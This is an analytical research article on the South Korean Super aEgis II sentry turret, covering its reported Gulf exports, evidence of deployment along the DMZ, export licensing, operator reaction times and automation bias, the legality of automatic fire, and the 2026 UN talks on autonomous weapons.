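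If the turret had a manual mode by 2010, the simplest account, in which it was fully autonomous until customers asked for restraints, cannot be right. But a manual mode differs from human confirmation, in which the gun does everything up to the shot and then waits for a person to approve it. With only autonomous and manual modes, buyers would have to either trust the software with the whole engagement or give up the automation they had paid for. Prospective users may have been asking for something in between.

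This reading fits the dates fairly well. SIPRI's word "prospective" implies that the request came before a purchase, and according to New Atlas, DoDAAM was already exporting to the Emirates in December 2010. If the Emirates made the request, it probably came while DoDAAM was still developing the turret or negotiating the sale, and the first exported guns may already have had the safeguards. If a later customer such as Qatar made it, DoDAAM could have revised the turret at any time between 2010 and 2015. It seems less likely that DoDAAM sold turrets with no human control over firing and added it later, because the request would then have come from existing users rather than prospective ones, and the turret already had a manual mode in 2010. The password is the only safeguard with no trace before 2015, so it is the most likely to have been added late.

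The older aEgis may already have required human confirmation before firing in its semi-automatic setting. The Korean wording for that setting in 항공우주 could describe either human confirmation or ordinary remote firing. The gun also had a safeguard setting that confined it to an assigned area.

No Korean-language interview with a DoDAAM engineer or a buyer seems to confirm the request independently. The closest source is the profile in 항공우주, which also relies on the company. However, it appeared about six years before governments began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, when DoDAAM had less reason than in 2015 to present itself as cautious, except to customers. The profile does not credit any customer with the semi-automatic setting, but it places the Middle Eastern export talks in the same period, so a foreign buyer could have prompted even that earlier safeguard.

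## Where the turret was sold and used

The only foreign buyers named in accounts of the Super aEgis II are Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The press probably got both names from DoDAAM, and neither government seems to have confirmed a purchase. The South Korean army has openly described remotely fired machine guns on the Korean border, but press reports about them do not name the maker.

### The Gulf customers

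The evidence is better for a sale to the Emirates. New Atlas reported in December 2010 that DoDAAM was already exporting the turret there, and StrategyPage wrote in April 2011 that some had gone there. The 2015 BBC feature also named the country, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. All three reports could have come from the same sales staff, but if DoDAAM had invented this customer, it would have risked being contradicted by Emirati officers, who go to the same arms fairs. Some kind of sale probably took place, though it may have been small. "Exporting" could describe a few guns for a trial, and no account gives a number, a price or a delivery date.

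The BBC feature is the only source for the sale to Qatar. In 2011, StrategyPage mentioned only the Emirates, so the Qatari sale, if real, probably came between then and 2015.

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that DoDAAM "reportedly" exported the turret to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, "where it is used to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure". Only the export is qualified by "reportedly", so the use reads as established fact, though both claims come from the same feature article. Their map uses more cautious wording, listing both countries among those that "allegedly" use such guns. They do not name a base or say what kind of infrastructure the turret protects. An air base would suit the gun because it has a long fence, open ground and few people with a reason to walk there.

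StrategyPage claimed in 2020 that "several" Gulf states use the turret, and that the exported guns have had "a few incidents" of people entering the forbidden area. This would be the only published hint that a real intruder has entered an area guarded by a Super aEgis II. The item cites no source for the incidents and does not report what the operators did.

Older DoDAAM guns may have gone abroad with Korean troops. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention an allegation that the South Korean army used the Athena, DoDAAM's armed ground vehicle, in combat in Iraq, but note that there is very little public information. The Korean contingent mostly did reconstruction work around Irbil, so guard duty at its base seems likelier than combat. The contingent left Iraq in 2008, two years before the Super aEgis II appeared.

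| Claim | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Emirates had bought some turrets by 2010 or 2011 | New Atlas, StrategyPage and the BBC feature, all probably from DoDAAM | Probable |
| Qatar had bought some by 2015 | The BBC feature, relayed by Boulanin and Verbruggen | Plausible |
| The Gulf turrets guard air bases and infrastructure | The same feature | Plausible, but with no site named |
| Intruders have entered areas guarded by exported turrets | StrategyPage, unsourced | Weak |
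| The South Korean army bought most of the turrets | StrategyPage, unsourced | Weak |

### Whether official records would show a sale

An entry in an official register would be strong evidence because it would not depend on the maker's publicity, but a missing entry would mean very little, since most registers leave out such equipment.

SIPRI, which published Boulanin and Verbruggen's study, also keeps a database of international transfers of major weapons. The New Arab's *The rise of South Korea as a key arms dealer* (2025), for example, cites it for Egypt's deal for an estimated 216 K9 howitzers, with deliveries planned by 2028. The database also covers some turrets for armoured vehicles if the gun is at least 12.7 mm in calibre, so a Super aEgis II might just qualify on an armoured vehicle but not on a tower at an air base.

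The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms relies on governments to report their own exports and imports each year. Its main category for guns covers calibres of 75 mm and above. A 12.7 mm machine gun counts as a light weapon, and governments can choose whether to report those. A mount without a gun fits no category. Army Guide lists several weapons that fit the turret, so DoDAAM may well have shipped the mount and left the customer to supply the gun. South Korea could then have filed a complete report without mentioning the turret.

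Company records have similar limits. Larger private firms in South Korea must publish audited accounts, which sometimes separate exports from domestic sales but rarely identify a foreign army or a particular product. Listed companies must disclose more. Military Embedded Systems' *Counter-drone remote weapon systems from EOS ordered by UAE* reports that EOS, a listed Australian maker of gun stations, announced a $124 million order from the Emirates. However, the company's statement names the customer as Generation 5 Holding, a company, so it is unclear who will use the guns.

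Government announcements tend to cover much larger deals than a batch of gun turrets. The New Arab's account of Korean arms sales to the region covers air defence missiles, fighters, tanks and howitzers, and hopes for $15 billion of contracts with the Emirates. Gulf armed forces may also buy perimeter security as a package from a contractor, and the tender might then list cameras, fences and a control room but not the gun.

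### Guns in and along the DMZ

South Korea has put remotely fired machine guns inside the demilitarized zone. The clearest evidence comes from an exchange of fire on 3 May 2020, when North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post near Cheorwon. Ten days later Yang Nak-gyu, a defence reporter at Asia Business Daily, published a timeline of the incident based on the military's account.

Soldiers at the post heard the impacts at 7:41 a.m., and at 7:56 the battalion commander ordered them to shoot back. Between 8:01 and 8:04 they tried to fire a K-6, a 12.7 mm machine gun, remotely from the control room. The gun did not fire, and three attempts to fix it failed. The regimental commander, who was watching by video, then ordered fire from a lighter K-3 machine gun, which began at 8:13. At 8:18 the division commander ordered the soldiers to fire a K-6 by hand. The military traced the failure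 to a broken firing pin, the metal rod that strikes the cartridge.

The day after the shooting, Yang recalled in *Three Unresolved Questions About the GP Shooting* that the military had announced in 2016 that it had finished installing remote firing systems at its frontline guard posts and general outposts. The guard posts are inside the Demilitarized Zone, and the general outposts form a line just south of it. Soldiers in the control rooms were supposed to watch distant movement day and night and fire from there if the enemy attacked.

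The armistice therefore did not keep remotely fired heavy machine guns out of the zone, which further weakens Boulanin and Verbruggen's inference that sentry guns were never fielded there. United Nations Command (2020), which oversees the armistice on the southern side, found that both Koreas violated it on 3 May, but its finding was about the exchange of fire. The SIPRI study also cites a July 2010 newspaper article headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ" for details of how many people operate Samsung's SGR-A1, so the article was evidently about Samsung's gun and not DoDAAM's. Boulanin and Verbruggen may still be right that the Super aEgis II was never fielded in the zone.

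Only StrategyPage claims that the gun that failed in 2020 was a Super aEgis II. In June of that year it called the failure unexplained and suggested that the sensors might have found nobody to shoot at, although the military had disclosed the broken firing pin more than three weeks earlier. It also wrote that the South Koreans fired back with about 30 small-calibre bullets, but half of the 30 rounds came from the 12.7 mm K-6. These errors make the article a poor source on who built the gun.

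The guard post also had little need for a sentry gun. According to Yang, both sides usually keep the weapons at their guard posts aimed at a fixed target opposite, so they can hit it at night or in poor visibility. Fog had cut visibility to between 0.5 and 1 km that morning. A gun already aimed at a known building does not need software to find people, so an ordinary remote weapon station from any maker could have done the job. Yang's two articles describe remote observation and firing but not automatic detection.

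StrategyPage's claim that the South Korean army bought most of the turrets for the DMZ would imply a fairly large order. In 2011 StrategyPage estimated that 16 or 17 towers could cover Israel's 51 km border with Gaza, or about one every 3 km. At that spacing, the roughly 250 km DMZ would need around 80 towers, and probably more in the mountains. If DoDAAM had supplied a programme of that size by 2016, Boulanin and Verbruggen would probably have listed the South Korean army among the turret's users in their 2017 SIPRI study, but they write only of "potential deployment". This is not conclusive, because the army may have kept its supplier's name secret and the study seems to have missed the 2016 announcement.

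The 2011 StrategyPage report that South Korea was installing Super aEgis II towers "along the DMZ" could be a garbled account of an early stage of the same programme. The dates fit, as does the description of human operators deciding whether a turret may fire. The turret's name fits less well, because the report seems to mix up several guns.

There are remote weapon stations in the DMZ, but there is very little evidence that any of them is a Super aEgis II. There seems to be no evidence that a gun there has ever fired automatically. In the one incident with a published timeline, a battalion commander had to give the order to fire the remote gun. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said this was the normal rule for heavy weapons, although the commander of a guard post can act first.

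### Who licenses the export

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export any "strategic item". The trade ministry licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), which buys weapons for the armed forces, licenses military goods. The Defense Acquisition Program Act requires further approvals for equipment that the state has designated as defence materiel. For the most important items, a firm needs DAPA's agreement before it negotiates or bids abroad. A privately developed turret may never have been designated, but it would still have needed a licence as a military item.

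South Korea bases its list of military goods on that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states with common export controls. Entry ML1 covers machine guns up to 12.7 mm and special mountings for them, so a mount needs a licence even when exported without its gun. The 40 mm grenade launcher falls under ML2, for heavier weapons. ML5 covers fire control, including equipment for acquiring, tracking and recognising targets, which is most of what the Super aEgis II adds to a mount.

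These entries would cover the turret in the same way whether it fired by itself or waited for a password and a command. Software has its own entry, ML21, so DoDAAM would probably need a licence to send a customer an update that added automatic fire. But if the turret already contained all three modes when it left Korea, the customer could switch between them without any further export, and a licensing officer would have no reason to review the change.

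South Korea's published grounds for restricting an arms export concern international peace, national security and diplomatic friction. Officials also consider the end user. No criterion seems to mention autonomy or human control. In September 2024 South Korea hosted an international summit on military AI. Its closing document called for appropriate human involvement in the use of such systems, but it is not binding and is not part of the licensing rules.

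DAPA could still have attached a condition to a particular licence, such as a requirement that the gun not fire without an operator. Licence conditions are not normally public, so it is possible that the South Korean government wanted the turret's safeguards and DoDAAM preferred to credit its customers. There is no direct evidence for this, and commercial incentives make it less likely. Ryan Bohl, an analyst at the risk consultancy RANE, told The New Arab that pro-Western states in the region "want to avoid end-use requirements as much as possible". A rule against changing the firing mode would be such a requirement, and South Korea, which wants to become the world's fourth-largest arms exporter by 2027, would have reason not to impose one on a good customer.

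The Arms Trade Treaty has no test for autonomy either. It obliges governments to refuse some exports outright, for instance when they know the arms would be used in genocide or attacks on civilians. For other exports, they must assess the risk that the arms will contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. An official could count automatic fire as part of that risk, since these guns cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but the treaty does not require this.

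It is also doubtful that the treaty covers the turret. The treaty covers heavy machine guns as light weapons, but it covers parts and components only if they are exported in a form that allows someone to assemble the weapon, and nobody can assemble a machine gun from a motorised mount. In any case, the treaty became binding on South Korea only in 2017, the year after ratification. The reported sales to the Emirates and Qatar, and the customers' request for safeguards, came earlier.

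### Whether it is still on sale or in use

There seems to be no report from 2025 or 2026 of DoDAAM selling, upgrading or servicing a Super aEgis II. Craft lists the company as active, but its undated summary does not name the turret. The summary mentions submarine control simulators, airborne recording systems, unmanned surveillance systems, robots and "other products", and the last two could include the gun. DoDAAM could be active without still making the turret, so the listing is weak evidence that it does. Korean trade publications may contain more recent information.

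South Korea still keeps heavy machine guns on the border. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in July 2026 that a unit on the western section of the DMZ had changed its policy on loading its K6 guns, apparently to prevent accidental shots, without the Joint Chiefs of Staff knowing. Soldiers normally keep these guns loaded so they can respond at once. On 23 April 2025, one of the guns accidentally fired a round toward North Korea. The report does not mention DoDAAM or remote firing.

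DMZ War's *Misfire in the ‘Z; Weapon Likely Unfamiliar to Many DMZ Vets*, a blog post about an accidental shot during weekend training, describes a gun called the "KR-S" as a remote-firing version of the American .50-calibre machine gun, which has the same calibre as the K-6. DoDAAM does not seem to have used that name for any of its guns. If the blog is right, remotely fired guns remained in service near the border, and at least some were probably made by another company.

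In the Gulf, newer gun stations are competing for a different job, shooting down drones. The Emirati order from EOS was for the Slinger, which is meant for that. Janes reports that the Bullfrog, which can carry a 12.7 mm gun, can also engage small unmanned aircraft, according to its maker, Allen Control Systems. DoDAAM advertised the Super aEgis II for finding people. Its barrel rises only to 60 degrees, so it could not hit a drone directly overhead, and its listed sensors and published ranges don't cover small drones.

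The exported turrets could still be in use. Any delivered to the Emirates in 2010 would now be about sixteen years old, and a gun mount can last for decades if someone replaces its motors, cameras and computers. An air force with one on its perimeter would have little reason to announce that it was keeping or removing it. The contract Janes describes for the Bullfrog includes operator training, technical assistance and maintenance, but no comparable agreement for DoDAAM's turret seems to be public.

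## What human confirmation adds, and when automatic fire could be lawful

The in-the-loop setting, which DoDAAM said all its customers were using in 2015, stops the turret from firing without a human order. The operator can prevent a shot at the wrong person only if they can tell who is on the screen and take the time to look.

### What the password and the trigger press guarantee

If the lock works, an army knows after a shooting that someone with the password sat at the console and that someone gave the command to fire. They may be different people if the gun stays unlocked across a change of shift, but there is still a person to question, which matters legally. Heyns (2017), a lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, argues that the right to life requires accountability and that it is unclear whom to hold responsible when a robot makes a mistake. Human confirmation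 makes responsibility clearer, although an operator could still blame the software for a misleading alarm.

Requiring human confirmation does not guarantee that the operator will see anything the software missed, because both use the same cameras. If the thermal image at 1,500 metres is too coarse to show a rifle, the operator cannot see it either. The operator's main advantage is knowledge from other sources. They may know that a patrol is due back at two in the morning, or that farmers work the field beyond the fence at harvest time, and they can phone the gate to ask. They can also speak to the person through the turret and watch what happens. An operator without a duty roster or a telephone loses most of this advantage.

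DoDAAM's published specifications do not describe what the operator sees on the screen when the alarm sounds. If the display draws a box around a figure and labels it a target, the operator has to find a reason to reject the software's conclusion, whereas an operator shown only the picture has to reach a conclusion unaided.

At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation similarly said that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The observation is fair, though the delegation had an interest in making it, since the United States prefers to require "judgment" rather than "control" and holds that automation can itself carry out a human judgment.

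Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which is how far one can trust the machine's performance. A password adds direct control, but indirect control would require test results, and DoDAAM has published none.

If the operator is asleep, distracted or busy with another turret, the gun won't fire in the in-the-loop setting, because it needs the operator's command, but it can fire in the on-the-loop setting. An override is also useful only if the supervisor has time to use it. A turret that announced a target and waited a minute before shooting would give its supervisor a chance to step in, whereas one that fired as soon as it had aimed would not. Published descriptions of the turret don't mention a delay.

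The requirement for human confirmation may not last after delivery. It is probably a software setting, which someone with the right access could change in seconds without a new export licence. A switch that physically interrupts the firing circuit until somebody closes it would be harder to bypass, and an inspector could check it. Without such a switch, the customer's commanders could remove the safeguard whenever they wanted, and they would have most reason to do so during an attack.

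### How long there is to decide

The usual argument for letting a weapon fire without human approval is that a person would react too slowly, as with the systems that protect tanks. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a tank system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away.

People on foot leave a sentry gun's operator far more time than cars do. The table shows how long something takes to arrive once the turret can detect or recognise it. By the Johnson criteria, the turret can recognise a person at up to 750 metres by day and 550 at night. A car is about 1.5 metres high, three times a person's width, so by the same reasoning the turret should recognise it as a car at three times the distance.

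| Approach | From detection, by day (3 km) | From detection, at night (2.2 km) | From recognition, by day | From recognition, at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.5 m/s | 33 minutes | 24 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Running, 5 m/s | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 150 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Car, 20 m/s | 150 seconds | 110 seconds | 112 seconds | 82 seconds |

The times for the car are probably low, because on open ground the turret should also detect a car from further away than a person.

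An operator might need 45 seconds to look at the screen, call out a warning, enter the password and fire, though this is a guess and a practised crew might be quicker. A walking person covers about 70 metres in that time, so automatic fire gains almost nothing. It could even be a disadvantage, since it gives up the extra minutes that offer the best chance to learn who the person is. A runner covers 225 metres and, by day, is still more than 500 metres away when the operator is ready.

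The car is a harder case. By day it covers 900 metres while the operator prepares, and is then still about 1,350 metres away. The gun's effective range is a little under 2 km, so an automatic gun could have started shooting about half a minute earlier. At night the car would be about 750 metres away, with less than 40 seconds left. Half a minute might determine whether a car bomb reaches the gate of an air base. But a picture of a car doesn't show who is in it, and the driver may be a lost contractor. Concrete blocks that force cars to slow down would add the same half minute without anyone having to trust the software.

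Automatic fire also helps when there are too many people for one operator to check. If thirty people approach together on foot and the operator takes 20 seconds over each, the checks last 10 minutes, but the group can reach the turret about 8 minutes after becoming recognisable. An operator responsible for several turrets could be overwhelmed by fewer people. Poor visibility and broken ground can also leave too little time for checks. A person who climbs out of a ditch 100 metres away can run to the turret in 20 seconds.

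The tedium of guard duty does not justify automatic fire either. The turret can wake a dozing guard as soon as something moves, and a guard who has minutes to respond does not need the turret to fire on its own.

### A thousand detections

The value of an operator's approval also depends on who is in front of the gun. The numbers here are invented because no one has published real ones. Suppose the turret detects 1,000 figures and passes each to an operator, who judges both hostile and non-hostile figures correctly 95 percent of the time. "Hostile" here means someone the law would allow the operator to shoot. Under automatic fire, the gun shoots at everything it detects.

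| | 1 of 1,000 is hostile | 900 of 1,000 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire: shots | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Automatic fire: shots at hostile people | 1 | 900 |
| Human confirmation: shots approved | about 51 | 860 |
| Human confirmation: shots at hostile people | about 1 | 855 |
| Human confirmation: hostile people not shot at | almost none | 45 |

If one figure in 1,000 is hostile and the operator wrongly approves 5 percent of the other 999, confirmation prevents about 950 wrong shots, but about 50 of the 51 approved shots are still wrong. For even half the approved shots to be right, the operator would have to be correct 99.9 percent of the time, which is unrealistic with a blurred thermal image.

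When 900 of the 1,000 are hostile, the operator wrongly approves only 5 of the other 100, so more than 99 percent of the approved shots are right. Automatic fire is right 90 percent of the time. It also hits the 45 attackers the operator would have let through, but it fires 95 more wrong shots. A commander under assault might well accept those wrong shots to stop the 45 attackers.

An ordinary night at a border or an air base fence is much closer to the first column, so the operator there should almost never fire based on the picture alone. A second person helps, and Samsung's SGR-A1 reportedly needs at least an operator and a commander. If two people each judged independently with 95 percent accuracy and both had to approve, the 51 shots would fall to three or four. But two people looking at the same poor picture tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

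A loudspeaker warning could reduce mistaken approvals about as much as the second person does. If 95 percent of the harmless figures turned back when warned, the operator would have only about 50 left to judge and would wrongly approve firing on two or three. But animals don't follow instructions, and a defector may keep walking because going back is more dangerous, so somebody still has to interpret the response.

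The example assumes that the operator judges every alarm. If the operator approves one alarm in five without checking and judges the rest as before, the number of shots in the first column rises from 51 to about 240, and still only one of them is right.

### Whether people check what the machine tells them

Experiments suggest that people often approve a computer's recommendations without checking them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 students in a simple flight simulator and gave half of them a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. When it failed to point out a problem, its users responded about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When it recommended the wrong action, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments,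 which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

The most serious mistake at a gun console is following a wrong recommendation. The students had better evidence than a guard would, because their instruments were always correct, but they were not trained pilots and a crash would not have killed anyone.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to the decision to shoot. In two experiments that simulated drone warfare, more than 500 participants saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say which it was. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in most cases. Accuracy fell from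 about 70 percent for first answers to about half for final answers, no better than chance.

The test relied on participants' memory of pictures shown for less than a second, so they were unsure and had more reason to take advice. A guard has minutes and a live picture, but is also uncertain when looking at a shape two pixels wide. The result therefore probably applies best at long range and at night.

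Training may not solve the problem. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with the option of advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An operator who has taken a short course on the turret might be in that middle group. However, the study measured general knowledge of AI, whereas a guard who has watched the same fence for a year has learned how often this particular turret is wrong.

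That experience could have the opposite effect. If nearly every alarm turns out to be a deer, guards learn to dismiss alarms, and the likely mistake becomes ignoring a real intruder. This is safer for harmless people than approving fire without checking, but it defeats the purpose of the gun. Automation bias would be a greater danger with better software, because an operator who has repeatedly seen the turret get it right has little reason to look closely at the next alarm.

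Professional crews also make this kind of mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. That is less time than a sentry gun's operator has against someone on foot, but close to the time they would have against a speeding car. The experiments and the Patriot case make it likely that a turret operator would sometimes approve a wrong target, but they don't show how often this would happen with this gun. Measuring that would require testing its real operators with its real display, including false alarms that they didn't know were part of a test.

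### The legal dispute over automatic fire

Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of verification requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. All three are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which South Korea, Qatar and the Emirates have joined.

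Boulanin and Verbruggen describe two views on whether a sentry gun may lawfully fire by itself. Some lawyers argue that it never may, because it cannot tell civilians from soldiers or weigh proportionality. Others argue that legality depends on the setting, and that automatic fire raises no legal problem where it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and the circumstances make the use of force proportionate. The DMZ is the standard example of such a setting.

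A turret's inability to tell a civilian from a soldier is not enough to make automatic fire always unlawful. An artillery shell can't tell them apart either, and armies may lawfully fire shells because people decide where they land. An argument against all automatic fire must also show that nobody has made such a decision about the person the turret shoots.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the particular person or object. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person attacked, so nobody can fully discharge it when they switch the weapon on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, suggests instead that the operator must finish verifying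 before launching the weapon.

Both positions cause difficulty for a turret on a fence. If the operator must verify everything in advance, a gun left in automatic mode for months can hardly comply, since nobody can know that far ahead who will approach. If the duty continues after activation, the turret's software or a supervisor has to verify the target when a person appears, and the software relies mainly on heat and motion. Sari adds that proportionality can be assessed only after verification, because the rule applies to attacks on lawful targets. A commander who has not verified the target therefore cannot complete that assessment in advance either.

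Where only one figure in 1,000 is hostile, automatic fire would be unlawful on either view, because the other 999 people or animals are not lawful targets and civilians are present. Human confirmation would not automatically make the shooting lawful. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and an operator who knew that 50 of 51 approved shots would be wrong could hardly claim to have no doubt.

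If 900 of 1,000 targets are hostile, whether automatic fire is lawful depends on who or what the other 100 are. Shooting deer does not breach these rules. If they are farmers, the assumption that no civilians are present is false, and 90 percent accuracy does not change that, since the law sets no acceptable error rate. If they are soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, shooting them would be unlawful even with no civilians present, because the law protects anyone who is out of the fight. The two conditions that Boulanin and Verbruggen list leave out this group. The SGR-A1's reported ability to recognise raised arms would help a little, but it might not identify a wounded soldier who is crawling.

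The DMZ is also a worse example than it seems. Most people who cross it are reportedly defectors, so on most nights it is close to the case with one hostile figure in 1,000. During an invasion, it could switch to the other case within minutes. Automatic fire from the same turret might then be lawful when it would have been a crime the day before, but only if somebody knew that the situation had changed and deliberately put the gun in automatic mode.

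The law on mines offers a precedent, because mines also kill without anyone approving the individual victim. International rules allow some long-lasting anti-personnel mines only inside a fenced and marked area that soldiers monitor. Lawyers who defend automatic sentry guns can point out that using a gun that warns people first is more careful than using a mine. But the rules require monitoring, and most countries, though not South Korea, have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

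Outside armed conflict, the legal standard is much higher. Human rights law allows lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life, and trespassing on an air base does not meet that standard. In *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, Brehm (2017) argues that the law of armed conflict is never the only law that applies to such weapons and often isn't the main one. She concludes that outside the fighting itself, a person must be continuously and actively engaged every time the weapon uses force. The turret's in-the-loop setting could meet that requirement if the operator does the job properly, but the on-the-loop setting probably could not, because it allows the operator to simply watch.

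For attacks during hostilities, Brehm asks for active and constant human control over each attack, which may be periodic as long as it is frequent, and for limits on the attack's area and duration. If she is right, the best case for lawful automatic fire is a short period when an enemy force is attacking across closed ground, the commander has good reason to believe that no civilians are there, and someone keeps watching and can stop the gun when a soldier surrenders. This is also when an operator would be too slow to approve each shot, so the military and legal arguments for automatic fire apply to the same short period, and neither supports leaving the gun in automatic mode on an ordinary night.

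Heyns also asks whether robots should have the power of life and death over people at all, even if they could follow the rules. He thinks giving them that power may violate the right to dignity. Someone who accepts that argument would reject automatic fire even in the assault, however good the software was.

### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

No treaty deals specifically with weapons like this one. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles left open whether there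 should be a treaty.

Since 2024 the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises as states reach provisional agreement. Many states favour two tiers, with a ban on systems that would be unlawful in all circumstances and limits on the rest. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons. At its mid-point, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on such an instrument. But the conference needed consensus, and Russia, the United States and Israel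 resisted committing to binding rules, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

The states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The options include a binding protocol, so the conference postponed that question. Press accounts of the result differ. ABC Color writes that 128 countries agreed to open formal negotiations, while NetNewsLedger describes continued work toward a possible accord. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes both the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the conference president speaking of "elaborating" an instrument. That word may explain the difference, because each side can read it in its own favor.

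Nakamitsu called the outcome a significant achievement. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so three opponents could not block one there, but a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they stayed out of it.

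The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, which would rule out the Super aEgis II's two autonomous settings everywhere, even in the empty zone under assault. The Secretary-General's proposal would ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, so a gun with a supervisor and a working override might face only limits on its use.

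Drafting details could matter as much. The chair's text of June 2026, as quoted by Sari, covers systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Read literally, this covers a turret with an autonomous mode even while a password blocks that mode. If the text instead refers to what a weapon does as configured, the turret becomes an autonomous weapon only when somebody changes the setting. That line is difficult to draw. For example, *Warfare* (2026), a short reference article, classes a sentry gun as out of the loop once a commander has switched it on, even though the commander can switch it off again.

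The CCW deals with weapons as means of warfare, so a new protocol might not cover peacetime air bases, where the exported turrets reportedly stand. South Korea was not among the early supporters of a ban, and even a binding protocol agreed in 2028 would apply only to states that chose to join it.

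## Whether export buyers decide how much autonomy a gun is sold with

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, so the armies that buy sentry guns are one of the few checks on how much the guns do by themselves. DoDAAM says its customers asked for safeguards on the Super aEgis II. If that is right, the gun is an encouraging example, because its buyers wanted less autonomy than the company could supply and their preference limited what it sold.

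Only DoDAAM's account directly supports the claim that export buyers limit how much autonomy a gun is sold with. Other weapons offer an indirect test, since something similar should have happened with them if buyers do hold vendors back. The buyers' reasons also matter, because some would last longer than others.

### Other explanations for the buyers' caution

| Explanation | Why someone would want human confirmation, or say so | What to expect of other weapons if it is right |
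|---|---|---|
| A general preference for less autonomy | Officers want to keep the decision to fire | Confirmation on most weapons, whatever the target |
| Fear of shooting one's own people | Staff, contractors and patrols pass the gun every day | Confirmation at busy bases, automatic fire over empty ground |
| Legal or reputational caution | A dead civilian brings inquiries and headlines | Confirmation on weapons that target people, automatic fire against radars and missiles |
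| Immature technology | The software makes too many mistakes | Automatic fire where targets are easy to recognise, and more of it as software improves |
| The vendor's interest in the story | A cautious image helps to sell a controversial gun | Vendors who praise their customers' caution to critics, whatever the customers actually do |

Most of these explanations are compatible with the claim that buyers limited the gun's autonomy, since they give buyers a reason to do so. Only the idea that DoDAAM shaped the story for its own benefit directly contradicts it. But some of the reasons would last longer than others. An army that distrusts the software will drop human confirmation when the software improves. One that fears shooting its own staff might drop it as soon as everyone is indoors during an attack. Legal caution should last as long as the law and the publicity do.

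### Guns that only raise the alarm

Two other sentry guns required human confirmation before DoDAAM unveiled its turret. Samsung finished developing the SGR-A1 in 2006, and the Israeli firm Rafael completed Sentry Tech in 2007. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, both can reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes control. Both companies designed their guns for their own country's border, and no export customer seems to have influenced the requirement for human confirmation.

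So a sentry gun could be put under human control without foreign buyers asking for it. But the two guns also make DoDAAM's story easier to believe. A buyer in 2010 could compare three sentry guns, and with two of them a person reportedly decided whether to fire, so it would have been natural to ask DoDAAM for the same.

South Korea invested in both the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II for possible use on the same border, but the SGR-A1 apparently lacked the Super aEgis II's automatic mode. The two guns would probably have been more alike if the army had specified how they should fire. It seems more likely that each firm made its own choice, and that DoDAAM, a much smaller company than Samsung, advertised full autonomy to stand out.

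The border guns also suggest that fear of shooting one's own people is not the main explanation, because the ground in front of a border fence is mostly closed and that fear should matter less there than at an air base. Legal and reputational caution fits better, at least for Israel, whose shootings along the Gaza fence are closely watched by journalists and human rights groups.

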